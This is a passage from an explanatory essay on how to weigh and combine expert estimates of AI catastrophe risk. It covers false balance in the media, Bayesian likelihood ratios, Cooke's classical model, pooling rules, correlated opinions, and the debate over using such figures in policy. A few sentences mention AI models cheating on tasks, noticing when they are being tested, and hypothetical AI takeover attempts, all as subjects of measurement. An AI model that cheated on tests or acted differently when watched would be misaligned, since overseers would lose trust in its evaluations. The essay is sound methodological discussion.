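Older studies suggest that extinction did not dominate the news in the long run. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed coverage in 27 countries and found that societal risks were the most prominent, while existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the news emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks, which it grouped together. Both studies predate Coxon's resignation, so Mollick could be right about autumn 2026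 and wrong about the years before. To show that extinction crowds out other subjects, though, a study would have to find that stories about jobs or fraud became rarer as stories about extinction multiplied. Frightened readers may instead have become more interested in everything to do with AI.

The second complaint is that commentators present reassurance as the verdict of experts. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, called extinction scenarios "far from an expert consensus" and cited three reports, including one by the AAAI panel on the future of AI research. That claim is true, but the editorial added that numerous technical analyses had found extinction threats "all but implausible", and it didn't name any of them.

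A lack of consensus that something will happen is different from a consensus that it won't. If one doctor in four thinks a lump is dangerous, the doctors have no consensus that it is, but the patient shouldn't feel reassured. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment vary too much to form a consensus, which supports the editorial's first claim, but many are too high to fit its second. The AAAI panel's survey finding about scaling up current methods doesn't support the second claim either, since it wasn't about danger. To its credit, the editorial said that even unlikely risks deserve to be taken seriously, and it called for independent audits and more testing.

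### One guest from each side

A producer who wants to be fair may invite one alarmed scholar and one dismissive one. In a field of 100 scholars where 10 are alarmed and 10 are dismissive, each of those groups would get half the airtime and the other 80 scholars would get none.

The programme could also mislead viewers about the typical estimate. Suppose the alarmed scholars put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, the moderates at 5% and the dismissive ones at zero. The median estimate across the field is 5% and the average is 9%, but a viewer who hears only the two guests and averages their estimates arrives at 25%. The programme would look the same if the field had 30 alarmed scholars and one dismissive one, so viewers couldn't tell which opinion was rare.

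News programs that paired a climate scientist with someone who denied the science made a settled question look open, a familiar problem known as false balance. AI risk is harder to report well because there is no consensus, so excluding guests who dismiss the risk would be as misleading as excluding those who are alarmed by it.

Debates are still useful for hearing arguments. Mitchell and LeCun could test the case for existential risk at the Munk Debate in a way that a moderate with no strong objection to it could not, and Goldman's novice needs to hear such exchanges to notice who answers whom. But the organisers choose to invite equal sides, so the balance on stage doesn't show how opinion is divided among researchers. A presenter could make this clear in one sentence before the guests begin, by telling viewers what share of AI researchers gave high, middling and low estimates of the risk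 in the latest large survey.

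## Turning the assessment into a weight

After correcting for lopsided coverage, a listener still has to decide how far each opinion should move their own estimate. That depends on what the scholar would have said if the facts had been different. If a scholar would have predicted disaster whatever the evidence, that prediction should move the estimate very little.

### What an opinion is worth as evidence

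Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that current training methods will produce dangerous AI systems. He then hears a cheerful scholar say they won't. Knowing the scholar's temperament, he estimates that the scholar would say this 90% of the time if the methods were safe and 60% of the time if they were dangerous.

Out of 1,000 cases like this one, the methods would be dangerous in 100, and the scholar would be reassuring in 60 of those. The methods would be safe in the other 900, and he would be reassuring in 810 of those. Of the 870 cases in which he is reassuring, 60 are dangerous, or 6.9%. His reassurance should therefore lower the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 7%.

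A warning from the same scholar should have a much larger effect. He would warn in 40 of the dangerous cases and 90 of the safe ones, so the listener's estimate should rise to 31% (40 out of 130). The right weight therefore depends on what a person says as well as on who he is. Hinton's first public warnings were probably stronger evidence than his later ones, because people already knew his view when he gave the later ones.

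Bayes' rule covers all such cases. The listener multiplies his starting odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the statement if the danger is real divided by the chance of hearing it if it isn't. The ratio is two-thirds for the scholar's reassurance (60% over 90%) and four for his warning (40% over 10%). If the scholar would have said the same thing either way, the ratio is one and the listener shouldn't change his odds, however eminent the scholar is. A financial motive to warn matters because it makes a warning more likely even if AI is safe. Ignorance of current models matters because it makes what the scholar says depend less on the facts.

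Opinions that come as percentages are harder to use, because the right way to combine them depends on where the experts started and whether they share evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay about combining forecasts, describes two experts who both start at 50%, collect separate evidence and end at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so their combined evidence favours it by nine to one, and a listener who trusts them should go down to 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the listener should go up to 50%. If they had read the same report, the second expert would add nothing and the listener should stop at 25%.

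Someone who hears two experts say "25%" therefore needs to know what probability each started from and how much of their evidence they share. People who estimate AI risk rarely mention either, so listeners usually settle for some kind of average.

### Equal weights and credentials

The simplest average gives every speaker the same weight. Nobody has to judge who is better, so nobody can adjust the weights to favour the answer they prefer.

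Giving everyone equal weight also works better than one might expect. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, analysed 33 studies in which specialists estimated uncertain quantities in their own fields. Only 87 of about 320 specialists scored above 0.05 on a test of statistical accuracy, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. But when Colson and Cooke weighted everyone in a study equally, the lowest score among the 33 combined estimates was 0.04. Overconfident people often make different errors, so pooling their ranges produces a wider and more realistic one. However, a very wide range may be of little use.

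Equal weighting also gives whoever chooses the panel a lot of influence over the result. A panel of three alignment specialists and one superforecaster will probably produce a much higher average risk estimate than one with three superforecasters and one alignment specialist.

Credentials can help decide who belongs on a panel. Saeri and colleagues required participants to have at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. A test by Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens suggests such requirements are sensible. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), they compared teachers at a technical training institution with its students, and the teachers did significantly better on technical questions.

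Finer distinctions between qualified people have worked less well. Colson and Cooke report that weighting scientists by citations can produce combined estimates with "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy. Letting experts rate one another doesn't solve the problem, because the ratings have little to do with who performs well, as in Burgman's workshops. Credentials are popular mainly because they are easy to check. A listener can look up a professorship in a minute, but testing a professor requires good questions and the professor's cooperation.

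### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", which sets experts' weights by testing them. Analysts have used it on subjects such as volcanoes, public health and aeronautics.

An analyst mixes the questions of real interest with test questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. Her three values form four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

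The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those percentages. For each band, the analyst calculates s × ln(s/p), where s is the share of true answers that fell in the band and p is the share that should have. He then adds the four results and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. The score is the approximate probability, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

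Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, five true answers fall in each of the two middle bands, and she scores 0.55. The second expert's ranges are too narrow. Three true answers fall below them, three above, and two in each of the middle bands, so he scores 0.002.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For example, an estimate that 5% to 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard is more informative than an estimate of 3% to 90%. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Within a study, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

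Colson and Cooke describe a study of what invasive species cost the Great Lakes region of North America. Nine specialists answered 13 test questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion. The specialist with the narrowest ranges scored lowest, while the one with the widest scored highest and received 65% of the total weight. Another received the remaining 35%, and the other seven received none, although all nine had strong professional qualifications. Equal weights gave similar middle estimates of the damage, and the main difference was that they made the ranges about a third wider.

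Whether Cooke's weights beat equal ones is disputed. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels and found that they did, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that such comparisons judged the weights with the same formula and test questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoided reusing the questions by setting the weights on some and checking them on the rest. Cooke's weights won in 26 of 33 studies, but these were still scored with the same formula, which multiplies calibration by information. On calibration alone Cooke's weights did worse than equal weights, and they won because their ranges were about twice as informative.

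The same article cites better evidence, from an analysis of the older panels that used a measure independent of Cooke's formula. On questions not used to set the weights, the middle estimate from Cooke's weights was closer to the true answer than the one from equal weights in 74% of comparisons.

### Test questions for a catastrophe

The method depends on the quality of its test questions. Colson and Cooke say that these should come from the experts' own field and resemble the question of interest. Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people do, and how well experts answer them doesn't predict how well they will do in their own field.

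Cooke and Goossens think the ideal subject for expert judgement is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The experiment is possible in principle but not in practice, and there are results from other animals to start from. They put the behaviour of a god at the other extreme, where there are no relevant measurements. AI catastrophe is somewhere in between. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on a task or notices that it is being tested. But nobody has a set of past AI takeover attempts, some successful and some not, from which to write 13 questions.

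*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, warns that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and that existing records of AI incidents are patchy, partly because developers publicise successes more readily than failures. Questions about benchmark scores are easier to write, but they test whether someone understands AI's capabilities rather than its risks. In the extinction tournament, accuracy on settled questions was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so weights based on such questions might be precise but irrelevant to long-term risk.

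Benchmark questions are also too similar to one another. If AI progresses unexpectedly fast, someone who expected slow progress will get nearly all of them wrong for the same reason. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three social-science studies with this problem and estimated that 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The four AI results that the superforecasters in the tournament thought so unlikely all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they were closer to one test than to four.

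Cooke's method could still help with parts of the risk question. An analyst could ask frontier practitioners and senior generalists how often the next model will cheat in a specified test, then weight their judgements about similar behaviour in later models by how well they predicted the result. Those weights would not measure anyone's understanding of pandemics or computer security.

### Combining four estimates

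Without suitable test scores, a listener has to choose weights some other way. They also need a rule for combining the estimates, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the result.

One fully specified question is "What is the probability that AI will cause the death of every human before 2100, with no assumption about what governments do in the meantime?" Suppose a senior generalist says 1%, a survey of published AI researchers gives 10%, a group of alignment specialists says 25% and a group of forecasters says 0.4%. These figures are invented. The medians from real surveys can't go straight into such a calculation, because the surveys asked about different outcomes and periods.

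The obvious rule is to average the probabilities. Another is to average the log odds, which means turning each probability into odds (10% becomes 1 to 9), taking the logarithms, averaging them and converting the result back into a probability. If one estimate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the average log odds drop nearly as much as if it had fallen from 10% to 1%, but the average probability barely changes.

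| Weight of the senior generalist | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Same as the others | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Double | 7.5% | 2.7% |

Doubling the generalist's weight lowers the combined estimate by about a fifth under either rule, while switching from averaging probabilities to averaging log odds cuts it by more than half. The choice of rule therefore matters more than whether a famous textbook earns its author double weight.

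A listener could also take the median, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses for experts' first estimates to limit the influence of outliers. In this example the median is 5.5% with equal weights, halfway between 1% and 10%, but it drops to 1% if the generalist counts twice. With so few estimates, the median can change a lot when one weight changes.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. If a listener believes that one of the experts has roughly the right model of the world and has no idea which, he should average their probabilities. Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives each possibility 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter replies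 that one can scale the figures up to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

The ordinary average has a weakness too, because high estimates dominate it. In the example, the alignment specialists' 25% keeps the average above 6% even if everyone else says zero. A commenter on the essay gives a more extreme case where nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look well worth buying.

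Averaging log odds has the opposite weakness, because one person who gives an unjustifiably tiny probability can pull down the whole group's estimate. If the forecasters in the example said 0.0004% instead of 0.4%, the average of probabilities would stay at about 9%, but the average of log odds would fall from 3.4% to 0.6%.

Other commenters point out that averaging log odds has done better on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One of them also found it more accurate in a simulation of experts who learned about an event at different times. His simulated experts with extreme estimates tended to know more. This may not be true of AI risk, where people with extreme estimates often seem to differ from others in their general view of how quickly the world changes. If the disagreement is mainly about which of these views is right, the ordinary average makes more sense. But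 the evidence for either rule comes from questions unlike this one, so a careful listener would calculate both averages and treat the gap between them as part of his uncertainty.

### When many voices count as few

These calculations count each group once, however many people it contains, so over a thousand surveyed researchers together have the same weight as one generalist. That may seem too little, but how much more weight the researchers should get depends on how independent their opinions are of one another.

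Averaging helps because people's overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel, however many people there are. If *n* speakers are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent speakers.

Ten speakers with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent speakers (10 / 6.4). Adding more speakers of the same kind hardly helps. A thousand would still count as less than 1.7, so they would deserve less weight than two people who reached their views independently.

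Dependence matters most when a close-knit group disagrees with an outsider. Suppose ten colleagues put a risk at 20% and an equally reliable independent scholar puts it at 2%. Weighting everyone equally gives an average of 18%, but counting the ten colleagues as 1.6 independent people gives 13%. Nobody has measured how correlated AI researchers' opinions are, so a listener can only guess from signs such as a shared employer, shared reading or a habit of quoting one another's figures.

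Language models are an extreme case. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey about extinction or similar disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

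Kauk warns that the 241 models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. They weren't simply repeating the 2023 survey's median of 5%. Most of them also can't have copied the 10% from AI Impacts' latest round, because half were released before March 2026 and that result came out in September. More likely, they blended many published figures, and their developers' training choices then affected the result.

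Some of the variation could reflect differences in the models' capability. Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. He considers it possible that more capable models have more information about what they can do, but says his data don't show this.

If someone added the 241 models to the four estimates above as separate estimates, the average would be 10%, and it would still be 9.8% if all four human estimates were zero. Counting the models as a single estimate would bring the average to 9.3%. Even that probably gives them too much weight, because they repeat the opinions of researchers who are already in the pool. This matters in practice because *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a method for estimating AI risks in which simulated experts have been tried alongside human ones.

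### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should occur. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a minute risk of extinction, but only from current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

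Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't make a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. The first is clearly better, but with a common scoring method it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference. So if someone puts the risk of extinction at 1% when it is really one in a million, no realistic track record would reveal their habit of overestimating tiny risks. They don't think combining forecasts helps either, because the forecasters may share the same biases.

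This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement, but a weaker argument that the figures are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring methods can severely penalize a forecaster for giving almost no chance to something that then happens. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so underestimates would go uncorrected too. The two explicitly leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

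Molly Hickman, then working for Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid estimates themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is.

She is right that a decision implies some estimate, though often only a rough one. Suppose a safety law is worth passing only if the risk is above 1%. A government that understands this is acting as if the risk is above 1% if it passes the law, and below 1% if it rejects it. It doesn't have to choose between the 9.1% and the 3.4% in the example above, since both are over the threshold. If the law were worth passing only above 5%, the answer would depend on the choice of pooling rule, and officials would have good reason to look for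 a policy that doesn't depend on that choice.

Hickman also argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear set of past cases. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, and by 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This example supports stating probabilities, but countries had invaded one another many times before, and the outcome was known within weeks.

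None of this makes the estimates reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes the public an explanation when its policies are burdensome, for example if it stops companies from releasing their models openly. An average of four guesses doesn't provide that explanation, so officials who cite one should be able to say which arguments persuaded them and what evidence would change their minds.

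### Deferring or judging the arguments

If the numbers are so shaky, a listener might do better to judge the arguments instead of weighing the speakers when the dispute is about reasoning that anyone can follow, such as whether today's harmless chatbots show that later systems will be safe.

But his own judgement is also an fallible estimate. He has had no more practice at predicting AI catastrophes than the experts have, and he knows less. An argument may convince him only because he has never heard the counterargument. He would do better to rely on people who test models when the question is whether models can tell they are being tested.

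Complete deference isn't possible either, because the experts disagree and he has to choose among them. If it became common, it would also be bad for everyone else, because a scholar who adopts the average opinion of her colleagues adds a response to the next survey but no new information.

People who mix the two approaches can easily count the same opinion twice. Suppose a listener reads the senior generalist's argument, finds it convincing and settles on 1% himself. If he then averages his own estimate with the four others, he gets 7.5%, and has in effect doubled the generalist's weight. The extra weight might be fair if he had checked the argument carefully and found independent support for it, but not if he had only found it well written.

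*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a procedure in which experts each make an estimate alone and write down their reasons. They then discuss their estimates and reasons, concentrating on where they disagree, and each makes a second estimate. A listener can take a similar precaution by writing down his own estimate before looking up anyone else's. If he later changes it, he can check whether he did so because of a new argument or only because someone important gave a different number.
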